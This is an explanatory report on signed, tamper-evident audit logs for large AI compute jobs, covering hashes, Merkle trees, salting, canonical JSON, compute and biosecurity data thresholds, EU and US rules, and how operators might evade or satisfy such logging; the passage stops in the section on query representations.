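# Signed audit logs for large AI compute jobs: how they work, what they cost, and whether distributed ledgers help

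## What the log is meant to prove, and the cryptography behind it

A signed audit log for AI compute has an entry for each AI job that exceeds a set size or uses a set class of data. Someone writes the entry, which contains short fingerprints of the job's inputs and outputs, signs it, and adds it to a log that nobody can change unnoticed. A regulator, a customer or a treaty partner can then check a company's later account of its computing against the log.

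Suppose a hospital suspects that a company trained a medical model on its patients' notes without consent, and months after the training an auditor asks which data the company used. The company holds all the evidence, namely the data folders, training scripts and server logs, and has a motive to edit it. If the company did use the notes, an engineer can delete them, regenerate the list of files, reset the dates and give the auditor a clean directory. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) contrasts digital files with laboratory notebooks, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide. A change to a digital file need not leave any mark on the medium that holds it. Ordinary server logs do not help much either. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for AI computing, calls them self-certifying because the organisation that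 produces the log also controls the system that could modify it.

The company in this example is the operator, which runs the computing and whose conduct is in question. The auditor checks that conduct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls them the "Prover" and "Verifier", terms from computer security, and its Prover can be a government as well as a firm. A job is one bounded piece of AI computing, and most jobs are either training or inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running the model over large amounts of data. The biggest training runs occupy thousands of chips for months. Fine-tuning is a shorter training run that starts from an existing model. Inference uses a finished model to answer queries, without changing its weights. The two differ greatly for record-keeping, because a training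 run has a few enormous inputs and one main product, while a day of inference can consist of millions of small queries and answers.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and salt

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. Haber and Stornetta require that the function be easy to compute and that it be infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a terabyte of patient notes. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the remaining characters show no visible relation either.

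The company could have hashed its training data in March and given the hash to someone outside the company. In November, the auditor would ask for the data, hash it again and compare the two hashes. If an engineer had removed even one note, the hashes would differ. A mismatch wouldn't show how much had changed, since it could come from a stray blank line or the deletion of a thousand patients' records.

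A digital signature lets the auditor check who vouched for a record, which a hash alone cannot do because anyone can compute one. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software computes a tag from the private key and the record, and anyone with the public key can check that the tag fits this record and this signer. The check fails if a single character of the record changes. The company can still sign a false entry, but it cannot easily disown an entry that carries its signature without claiming that someone stole its key.

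A published hash also works as a commitment because it binds its maker to data without revealing them, an advantage that Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) noted early on. The company publishes the hash in March and "opens" the commitment in November by producing the matching data, perhaps only inside a machine that both sides trust. For time-stamps, Haber and Stornetta reject a claim if the claimant cannot produce the matching document. An audit scheme needs the same rule, because otherwise operators could avoid scrutiny by claiming to have lost inconvenient files.

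A hash hides the data only if the data is hard to guess. If the committed item is a common query, or one of a dozen well-known public datasets, an outsider can hash each candidate and see which one matches. To prevent this, the operator adds a long random string, called a salt, to the data before hashing and keeps it secret until opening the commitment. The outsider would then have to guess the salt too. However, an operator that loses the salt can no longer open the commitment. Also, two jobs that used the same file with different salts have unrelated hashes, so the auditor cannot tell from the log alone that they used the same file.

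### A Merkle tree from four files

The company could hash its whole dataset as one long string, but then it would have to produce everything whenever the auditor wanted to check one file. A Merkle tree avoids this. In the version that Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe, each leaf of the tree carries the hash of one item, and each node above carries the hash of its two children's hashes, joined end to end. Take four files of notes, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining:

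| Value | Computation | After someone edits file C |
|---|---|---|
| hA | H(A) | same |
| hB | H(B) | same |
| hC | H(C) | different |
| hD | H(D) | same |
| hAB | H(hA ‖ hB) | same |
| hCD | H(hC ‖ hD) | different |
| root | H(hAB ‖ hCD) | different |

The edit changes hC, which changes hCD, which changes the root. To alter C and keep the old root, someone would have to find a collision at one of these levels, so one signed 64-character root commits the operator to all four files, and a root of the same length could cover four million.

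To check file C alone, the auditor needs C, hD, hAB and the signed root. The auditor hashes C to get hC, hashes hC with hD to get hCD, and hashes hAB with hCD to get a root that should match the signed one. This takes two extra hashes for four files and about twenty for a million, and the auditor doesn't need the other hospitals' notes. Salt matters here too, because without it the auditor could use hD to test guesses about D.

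The auditor's question in November is harder to answer, because the company may say that the hospital's notes were never in the set. A short path of hashes can show that a file is in a plain tree, but not that it is absent. To prove absence, the operator must either disclose all the leaves or keep them sorted, so that it can show the two neighbouring leaves between which the missing hash would fall. Even then, a reformatted copy of the notes would have a different hash, so proving that the original file is absent doesn't rule out that the set contains the notes in another form.

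### Unaltered, true, complete, permitted

Suppose the company logged a root in March, and in November the signature is valid and the data give the same root. The auditor then knows that the record is unaltered. These checks don't show that the record is true, that the set of records is complete, or that the job was permitted, and each of those claims needs its own evidence.

A log entry from March shows that the company had a dataset by March, but not that its chips read that dataset. An operator could log a clean dataset in the morning and train on another in the afternoon. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that neither hashing nor signing prevents a time-stamping service from issuing a false stamp. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log; they promise only that once a client has inserted an event correctly, nobody can hide or modify it without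 detection. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, an auditing system for fine-tuning and inference that checks stored data and computation separately. It verifies the integrity of the stored data, then re-executes part of the computation in protected hardware to check whether it produces the recorded results.

A true record can describe a forbidden job. Baker and colleagues call this "honest but non-compliant". Their examples are an operator that openly declares a deployment for which it lacks a required approval, and one that honestly declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences. In the hospital's case, the hash of the notes contains no information about consent, so the auditor has to look at the data, or run an agreed test on them, and then read the contract. Baker and colleagues also point out that verifying that a model took fewer than some number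 of operations to train doesn't establish whether that rule addresses the policy concern behind it, which requires a separate analysis.

Completeness concerns jobs that have no record. Numbering the entries in a log makes a deleted entry detectable, but not a job that was never logged. For this reason, Baker and colleagues divide verification into declared computing, which the operator has reported, and undeclared computing. For declared computing, the auditor checks that the reports are accurate and that the reported work has the required properties. For undeclared computing, the auditor has to rule out both large unreported uses of known data centres and unreported data centres. If both checks succeed, all large-scale computing complied with the rules. Truth and permission are checked on the declared side, and completeness on the undeclared side. The declared side also requires unaltered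 records, since there is little point in checking a report that its maker can still rewrite.

Showing that a developer has no undeclared workloads requires information from outside the log. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that wants to show it has not trained a model above some amount of computation. The developer would have to prove that none of its logged workloads contributed to such a run, and that the computation in all of them adds up to the full capacity of its data centres. Proving the second point requires a chip count from another source.

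Baker and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest check, because an operator that wants to cheat will do it where detection is least likely. If the operator can easily leave a job out of the log, a stronger hash function hardly helps the auditor.

### From time-stamps to compute governance

Early research was mostly about keeping records from being altered. Haber and Stornetta's time-stamping service numbers its certificates and includes information from the previous certificate, including a hash, in each new one. To backdate a document, the service would have to change certificates that its clients already hold. A year later, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta added trees so that the certificates would take less storage and less work to check. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital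 Document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*, where nobody can change it.

Schneier and Kelsey studied logs on a machine that an attacker may capture, or whose keeper may want to "rewrite history", first in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and then in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Their method protects entries made before the capture. After that, they write, the machine will log whatever the attacker wants, and cryptography can reveal deletion but not prevent it. This limit is serious for AI jobs because the operator controls the machine from the first entry, so there may be no honest period to protect. Crosby and Wallach did not assume an honest start and treated the log's keeper as wholly untrusted. They still relied on auditors to examine the log, since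 tampering goes undetected if nobody reads it, and on clients to submit their events correctly, but an AI company that keeps its own log is also the client.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed having the chip make the first log entry instead of the operator. The proposal comes from compute governance, the study of how governments might make and enforce rules on AI through the chips it needs. Firmware on each chip would briefly freeze the chip at random moments, take a snapshot of the part of the model's weights in its memory, and log a hash of it. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. For each logged hash, the operator must then supply a hashed transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Because the data and settings almost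 entirely determine the weights, the two parties can retrain selected segments on a cluster that both trust and check whether the transcript leads to the snapshot. The operator could also be required to log a hash of its data and settings at the start, before it can know which weights the chip will capture.

This design aims to show that the log is true and, with a directory of chip owners and random physical inspections, that it is complete. However, the methods then available for checking transcripts were heuristic, and other researchers had already fooled some of them. Shavit also notes that a company that voluntarily published hashed transcripts of its large runs would not prove that it had no others.

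Proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ in where the record is created. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign certificates of their own workloads. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a proof of concept in which a training platform records hashes and signatures as the job runs. The design in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* issues a certificate for every answer, with hashes of the query, the response and the list of model weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would hash the traffic at the edge of the data centre. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to software for designing biological sequences in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a research agenda for frontier training that makes real-time Merkle commitments a core component.

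Little of this is commercially available. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance mechanisms for inference, found no vendor that offers a certificate tying each output to its input, the model's weights and the protected hardware configuration. The closest it found were the signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's intermediate reasoning, but these signatures do not cover the final answer.

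## Which jobs must be logged: thresholds for compute and data

Nobody proposes logging every computation, so a logging rule needs a threshold above which jobs must be recorded. Most rules base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A second threshold, for sensitive data, can cover small jobs that fall below the compute threshold.

### Counting a training run

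An operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in training each token costs about six operations per parameter (the parameters are the model's weights). Two of the six belong to the forward pass, in which the model multiplies its input by the weights and adds up the results. The other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight. For P parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore

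C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give 6 × parameters × training tokens as an approximation of the training compute for large "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. By this formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The same model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

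An operator can also calculate the number of operations from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 5,000 of them would take about six weeks to complete the 9 × 10^24-operation run. An auditor with both counts can check one against the other.

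However, the two won't match exactly, because the chips also do work that the Commission leaves out of the legal total. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again, and the guidelines exclude this repeated work. They also exclude evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model from which the new one learns. The compute used to generate private synthetic data does count, even for data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the total includes the compute for all 100. Chip-hours alone therefore can't show whether a model is over the threshold. The job record also has to include the purpose of each job, and the auditor needs some way to check it.

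The guidelines also allow estimates to be off by 30% of the reported figure. An operator could use 1.17 × 10^25 operations, which would put its model over the threshold, and report 9 × 10^24 without exceeding the allowed error.

### Inference needs another unit

Inference uses only the forward pass, at about two operations per parameter per token. A request of 1,000 tokens, query and answer combined, takes 2 × 10^14 operations on the 100-billion-parameter model, so 50 billion such requests would be needed to reach 10^25. If each request counted as a separate job, none would reach a training threshold, and a threshold low enough to cover them would require a record for nearly every request.

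The rule therefore has to group requests before it counts them, by customer, by model or by time window. Counting by customer picks out heavy users, though a customer can open several accounts. Counting by model measures how widely an operator has deployed that model, but mixes one worrying user with millions of ordinary ones. Counting by time window gives a rate, such as 10^21 operations a day, which is five million of these requests. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that inference compute reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast, which could track risk if the model is capable of harm. A rule could combine all three groupings by requiring one record per customer, per model, per day, above a set volume.

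### Jobs that continue one model

A compute threshold has to apply to the total across a model's whole chain of checkpoints, because an operator can stop training, save the weights as a checkpoint and resume later. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations, and an operator trains a model with 6 × 10^24, saves it, and then runs another 6 × 10^24 from that checkpoint. Neither job reaches the threshold, but the finished model has had 1.2 × 10^25 operations of training. Lowering the threshold for single jobs to 10^24 doesn't fix this, because the operator could split the same training into fourteen smaller jobs. Each job record therefore needs a link to the checkpoint it started from and a running total of compute.

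Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the same provider later does to it belongs to the same model. A provider that expects to stay below 10^25 floating-point operations should still monitor the model's total compute throughout that life. If the total exceeds that threshold, or the provider learns that it will, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission.

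Compute is harder to count when one company modifies another's model. The guidelines generally treat the second company as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a second company could add 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.15 × 10^25, and still fall below the one-third mark of 3 × 10^24. The test is only indicative, and the Commission says it will look at individual cases, but a logging rule that copied the test would miss cases like this. The second company may not even know the original total, in which case the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. A signed running total supplied with the weights would give the company the actual number.

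### What a cloud provider can count

Many operators rent their chips, and the rental company's billing data shows which hardware each customer had and for how long. Heim and colleagues judge this very hard for the customer to falsify. Multiplying the total chip time by the chips' speed gives the most compute the customer could have used, which is also an upper bound for any single job. The billing data doesn't show whether the customer did one large training run, ten small ones or a month of inference.

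To tell these apart, the provider can look at power use, traffic between machines and, in some data centres, how busy each chip is. A frontier training run in 2024 would typically keep tens of thousands of chips under steady load, with regular communication among them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained classifiers on data from over 3,000 workloads and distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this result carries over to commercial data centres, because the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer with something to hide could also disguise its workload, though this would probably slow it down.

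The provider normally cannot see the customer's code, data or training settings. It therefore cannot tell whether a run started from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint, which it would need to know to add up the model's total compute. It also cannot tell whether the training data included pathogen genomes.

Customers can also divide a run between providers, so that each sees only part of the total. Heim and colleagues compare such tactics to splitting a bank transfer into smaller ones to avoid a reporting limit. They recommend that providers report in a uniform way and measure the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer that trains at frontier speed stands out even if it soon switches providers. This works only if the provider is independent of the customer, and some leading AI companies run their own data centres, so they would be counting their own compute. Undeclared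 compute is missing from both the provider's count and the operator's.

### Data thresholds and biology

Compute is a poor trigger for some risks, such as those from biological models. RoseTTAFold, a widely used program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has 130 million parameters. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimates that its training took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, on eight chips over four weeks, and would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices. The EU compute threshold is about 27,000 times higher, and even the special US threshold for biological models at the time, 10^23 operations, was about 270 times higher. A threshold low enough to include RoseTTAFold would also include a huge number of harmless jobs.

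The choice of data can matter more. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, cite experiments with Evo 2, a model of genomes whose developers had left out viruses that infect humans. After other researchers fine-tuned it on such viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the Covid virus escape immunity. The paper sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with stricter controls at each step:

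| Level | Data, in outline | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All data not listed below | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | Managed access, audit logs, monitoring for unusual use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals spread to new hosts, survive outside them or evade detection | Accredited users, hardware keys, watermarks |
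| BDL-3 | What makes viruses likely to infect humans more transmissible, more virulent or harder to treat | Approval of the use, work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential human pandemic viruses with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion | Pre-screening, stricter tracking inside the secure environment |

The audit logs that begin at BDL-1 are similar to the records this scheme needs. They show who accessed or changed data, when and how, and carry cryptographic signatures to reveal tampering. But they track access to data rather than compute jobs. A rule could link the two by requiring a job record whenever a job reads data at BDL-1 or above, however little compute it uses. The Bloomfield proposal covers only newly created data, so a rule modelled on it would miss jobs that use the viral genomes already in public databases. The levels are also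 provisional. Some models predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect, and the levels would need revision if that became common.

A data trigger also depends on how the data is labelled. Under the proposal, the lead scientist classifies the data before collecting it, an institutional or regional committee reviews the decision, and a new national Pathogen Data Board handles the more worrying kinds of experiment. Without that review, an operator could label a dataset BDL-0 and never create a record, and nothing in the log would look wrong. Honest operators could also disagree about the right label. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US rules for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. They want the Board to turn these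 definitions into objective rules that name virus families, data types and quantities.

### What the law asks for

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings duties to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft or attack. The European Commission can amend this threshold, but its *Article 51* page shows it unchanged as of 27 July 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The longer the threshold stays unchanged, the more jobs a logging rule tied to it would cover. In non-binding guidelines, the Commission expects providers to document how they estimated their compute, but the guidelines do not prescribe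 a signed record of each job.

Article 12 of the same Act does require logs. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the organisations that use a system monitor its operation. The requirement depends on the system's purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, so it can apply to a small model but not to a huge training run. The article does not require signatures or any other evidence against tampering, so a company could comply with ordinary server logs.

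The duty has also been postponed from August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it now starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

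In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and colleagues noted that the order did not address how to verify the reports. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, so the example model, with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, exceeds the European threshold but is at about one-eighth of the American one. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning together with the original run, which formally addresses the split-job problem. Both state laws rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, and neither requires a signed log of computing jobs. Audits, such as those required by Illinois's SB 315, still depend on the records available.

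## Input and output hashes: how a job is reduced to a record

A job record condenses a job into about a dozen short entries. Some are hashes, and others are facts that an auditor wants to read directly, such as the date and the compute used.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model of 8 billion parameters on 100,000 clinical notes, which average 500 tokens each. It goes through the notes once, 50 at a time, in 2,000 steps. This takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^18 operations, or about 80 minutes on one H100 at half its peak speed. The job is far below any compute threshold, but the patient data would trigger a record under a data rule. The record could look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

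| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Format | Job record, version 1 |
| Job identifier | FT-0317 |
| Purpose | Fine-tuning for clinical summaries |
| Start and end | 3 March 2026, 09:00 to 10:21 UTC |
| Starting weights | 7be19c04, from job PT-0002 |
| Dataset | Merkle root e40d3f1a, 100,000 notes, patient data |
| Code | 19f3a6d2 |
| Configuration | c86b02e7 |
| Final weights | 52d8f71b |
| Compute used | 2.4 × 10^18 operations |
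| Running total for the model | 7.200024 × 10^23 operations |
| Signature | Tag over all the fields above |

The hash of the starting weights ties the company to one particular model without revealing it. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI services, uses the same method to commit providers to the model they claim to run. If the company trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model, the final hash can cover the adapter alone. A record for a day of inference would have the same layout, with one Merkle root over the queries and another over the answers.

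The configuration needs the most care because it has to include everything that could change the result. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check outsourced fine-tuning. Before the work starts, the customer publishes the starting model, the dataset, the training policy, the number of steps and the details needed to repeat the run. Together these determine the batch order, the weight update rule, the random numbers and the numerical precision. If the company left the random seed out of its configuration file, runs with different seeds would fit the same record, and the company could later claim whichever run suited it.

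*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) makes this a formal condition that any two different events must differ in at least one encoded field. When the condition holds, one record can match two events only if someone finds a hash collision. The proof doesn't cover a design that omits a field needed to tell two events apart.

Designers also have to choose which fields to leave readable. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the time and the identifiers of models and datasets in plain text, so an auditor can pull up every event for one model between two dates. Kao hashes every field to the same length, because a longer record can reveal that an event involved medical images or a long clinical note. In the deployments Kao describes, 8 to 12 fields were usually enough. A record of twelve 256-bit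 hashes takes up 384 bytes plus a signature, but nobody can filter such records by date. The example record is a compromise, and anyone who reads the log can see when the company trained on patient data.

### Canonical form

A hash function works on bytes, and there are many ways to write the same record as bytes. These two lines contain the same settings in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

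`{"seed": 7, "steps": 2000}`

`{"steps":2000,"seed":7}`

A program that reads JSON treats two records that differ only in spacing as equal, but their hashes are unrelated. Without an agreed way of writing the record, a software update that changes the spacing could cause an honest company to fail an audit, and a dishonest company could blame any mismatch on formatting.

Before hashing, the parties therefore need to agree on a canonical form, which allows exactly one way to write each record. A common choice is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme of Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*. As pkg.go.dev's *JSON Canonicalization* summarises it, the scheme sorts field names but keeps lists in their original order, which may carry meaning. It also standardises how numbers are written. *AEX* (2026), which applies the scheme to the answers of AI services, gives the example that 1 and 1.0 count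 as the same number.

Even after sorting, a JSON text can contain the field "steps" twice, once with 2000 and once with 9000. Some programs keep the first value and others the last, so the company and the auditor could read different numbers under one valid signature. *AIREP* (2026), a format for records of AI decisions, requires software to check the raw text for duplicate names before a parser can discard one. It leaves the characters inside valid strings unchanged, so text that looks identical on screen can still hash differently. For example, the letter é can be stored as one character or as an e followed by an accent.

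Two carefully specified formats can also produce different hashes for the same data. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) sorts fields and removes spaces, as RFC 8785 does, but it writes é as an escape code, while RFC 8785 keeps the letter. The record therefore has to name its format and version, as the first line of the example does. *AIREP* and *AEX* also put a label for the object's type before the data when hashing, so that the hash of one piece of an answer cannot be mistaken for the hash of the whole.

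### A test on nearly four million chat records

Before chat data can be hashed, someone has to decide what one record should cover. *Large-scale conversational data auditability via cryptographic commitments and hash-chained audit-ledger verification* (Ortiz-Gárces, Palacios and colleagues, 2026) uses three public datasets. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat contain conversations between people and chatbots, and Chatbot Arena contains people's choices between two models' answers to the same prompt. The paper treats each prompt and its answer, or each prompt and its two competing answers, as one unit. Many conversations have several turns, so 1,870,989 source records became 3,971,887 units.

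Their software discarded 43,148 source records, or 2.3%, because they had empty prompts, missing answers or other gaps. That is sensible for a research dataset, but the same filter would leave queries out of an audit log. A query still uses compute if the system crashes before answering, and an operator could hide queries by making them look incomplete.

For each ordinary unit, the software hashed the prompt, the answer, the metadata and the moderation status separately, so an auditor could check a prompt without seeing the answer. A fifth hash covered those four together with the dataset, model and time. The software then grouped the records into blocks, normally of 1,000, and gave each block a Merkle root and the hash of the previous block.

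The researchers compared plain SHA-256 with HMAC-SHA-256, which mixes a secret key into each hash. On a test set of 139,258 records, averaged over five runs, the software created 6,805 records per second with plain hashes and 5,843 with the key, or 14% fewer. It checked about 135,600 records per second with either method. The researchers then altered the stored files in eight ways, including changing hashes, breaking the links between blocks and reordering blocks. The software detected all eight alterations and accepted the unaltered files. Because the researchers chose the alterations themselves, the test shows that the checks work as designed but doesn't measure how often they would catch a skilled forger.

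The study also left out the harder attack, in which someone who controls all the stored files changes a record and then rebuilds every later hash. Detecting this requires a trusted copy of some root stored elsewhere. Ortiz-Gárces and colleagues acknowledge this, and without such a copy their procedure reports only "internal consistency". They did not test storing roots outside the system. Their method also doesn't prove that the named model wrote an answer or that a dataset came from its stated source. The study used finished, public conversations, so it doesn't show whether a live service would capture every query.

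### Shards, shuffled batches and streams

A single hash would be enough for the example's configuration file, but for a dataset the company would use a Merkle tree. Very large datasets usually come in shards, which are files that each contain many documents. With one leaf per shard, the tree for a 60-terabyte dataset in one-gigabyte shards has 60,000 leaves. To open one shard, the operator hands over only that shard and 16 hashes, which total 512 bytes. If each shard's hash is the root of a smaller tree of documents, the operator can open a single document.

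*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each training example into a leaf together with its source, its licence and a digest of the preprocessing. The digest matters because a model trains on the processed text rather than the original file. Once the operator has published the root, an auditor can ask for random leaves. If 1% of the documents had no valid licence, 300 random draws would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The licence in the leaf is still the operator's claim, so the auditor would have to check it with the rights holder.

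A Merkle tree also fixes the order of its leaves, while training software normally shuffles the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a generator turns the seed and the step number into the list of examples for that step, so the operator doesn't need a second tree for the shuffled order. In the clinical job, the auditor could pick step 1,200, work out which 50 notes belong to it, and ask for those notes with 17 hashes each. If the notes are too sensitive to share, the operator can instead give a zero-knowledge proof that the batch came from the committed dataset, without revealing which notes it contained.

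Neither method shows that the chips read those notes. The Merkle root binds the trainer only to the dataset it committed to, which may differ from the one it used. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses Merkle trees to value training data, overstates this when it claims that the root binds the trainer to "the exact dataset used".

Some jobs have no complete dataset at the start, for example when a model trains on text that another model is still generating. The operator can hash each chunk before training on it and include in the final record a root hash that covers all the chunks.

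Streamed answers need a rule for where one hash stops and the next begins. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and colleagues, describes a device that hashes network traffic in groups of packets. Suppose a group has 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers have 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash, so the operator has to keep an index of which parts of each answer went into which hash. Small groups produce a huge number of hashes, while very large groups require the auditor to recompute a lot to check anything. Checking a single hash for a month of traffic would take a month of recomputation.

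### Guessing what a hash hides

Small groups also make it easier to guess what an unsalted hash hides. The attacker may be the auditor, who receives the hashes legitimately and wants to know what they hide. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised Bitcoin-mining chip, running at about 200 trillion hashes per second, could compute 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month. Language models choose each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so if a hash covers a standard message with only one token in it, the attacker needs a table of only 200,000 entries.

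There are 200,000^n possible sequences of n arbitrary tokens, and a month of guessing covers them up to n ≈ 3.9. Real text is much more predictable. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow at each point, there are 1,000^n possibilities, and a month is enough for about seven tokens, roughly the length of "The patient has no known allergies." A thousand chips would add only one more token. The estimate favors the attacker, because mining chips work on short inputs and the researchers expect hardware for longer messages to be 10 to 100 times slower.

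Longer blocks make this kind of search impractical. Ten plausible tokens give 10^30 possibilities, which one chip would take about 1.9 billion months to search. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together. But length doesn't protect text that the attacker already has. Anyone can guess a chatbot's standard refusal or a blank hospital form at the first attempt, even though both are longer than seven tokens.

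A secret salt protects these too. With a random 128-bit salt, the attacker would have to try up to 3.4 × 10^38 salts for every candidate text, which would take the same chip about 6.5 × 10^17 months. Current streaming messages also contain timestamps and other metadata, which can have a similar effect if the attacker doesn't know them. The researchers chose not to rely on this metadata because future formats may drop it.

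Salt matters most for the shortest fields. Without one, a field that can only be "approved" or "not approved" has two possible hashes, and anyone can compute both. Kao's construction uses equal-length fields, which hide the length of such an entry, but it doesn't require a salt, so the entry itself is exposed unless the designer adds a random value.

Each field also needs its own salt, because otherwise opening one field would expose the others to guessing. The internet standard *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) already works this way. It defines signed records whose holder can reveal some entries and withhold the rest. According to OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *sd jwt deep dive*, the issuer signs hashes of the entries, and the holder reveals an entry by handing over its salt, name and value. With a job record in this form, the company could show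 the auditor the job's compute total and keep the job's purpose private.

With keyed hashes, which the chat study used, the operator doesn't have to store millions of salts. But under one key the same prompt always gives the same hash, so readers of the log can see when a prompt recurs. That may help the auditor, but users might object. To recompute a hash, the auditor also needs the key or help from whoever holds it. Anyone who gets the key can test guesses against every record made with it, whereas with separate salts, opening one record leaves the others protected.

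### Keeping the originals

The operator can later prove what it hashed only if it still has the exact original data and the salt or key. For the fine-tuning job, the company has to keep the notes, the code, the configuration, the starting and final weights, and the rule it used to turn them into bytes.

Cankaya and colleagues would require the operator to store everything the device hashes, including the formatting around each token, for as long as the agreement lasts. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the provider keeps the trained weights at regular intervals, along with whatever else is needed to resume training from each point. The auditors choose which intervals to check only after the provider has committed to all of them, so the provider can't discard any early. The stored data can be large, and keeping it accounts for much of the cost of logging.

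This duty can conflict with privacy. If a patient withdraws a note, the company can delete it and its salt but keep the hash in the tree, and the auditor can still check every other note. A dishonest company could falsely claim that a patient withdrew the note the auditor most wants to see, so the company should have to document each deletion request.

Hashes don't reveal what the data means, even when every original is in storage. An auditor looking at 100,000 hashes can't tell which came from clinical notes and which from recipes, or whether two queries ask for the same thing in different words. To find the queries on a given topic without opening all of them, the auditor needs a field that preserves some of their content.

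## Query representations: making records searchable without storing the queries

A query representation is an extra field in the job record that keeps enough of the query's content for investigators to search by topic. If a service logged only salted hashes, an investigator with all the salts could find only queries whose exact wording they guessed. Guessing "How long do anthrax spores survive in soil?" would not find "How long can anthrax spores last in soil?", because the two have unrelated hashes.

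If the field lets an auditor tell that two queries are about the same subject, it also lets a thief or competitor who gets hold of the log do so. Salting the field doesn't help, because that would hide the similarity from the auditor too. Designers can only choose how much content the field keeps and who can search it.

### Category labels

The operator can run each query through a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and store the resulting label, for example "virology" with a confidence of 0.93. The auditor can then count virology queries by customer or by week. A label takes up a few bytes and reveals only the query's subject, though some subjects, such as HIV treatment, can be sensitive.

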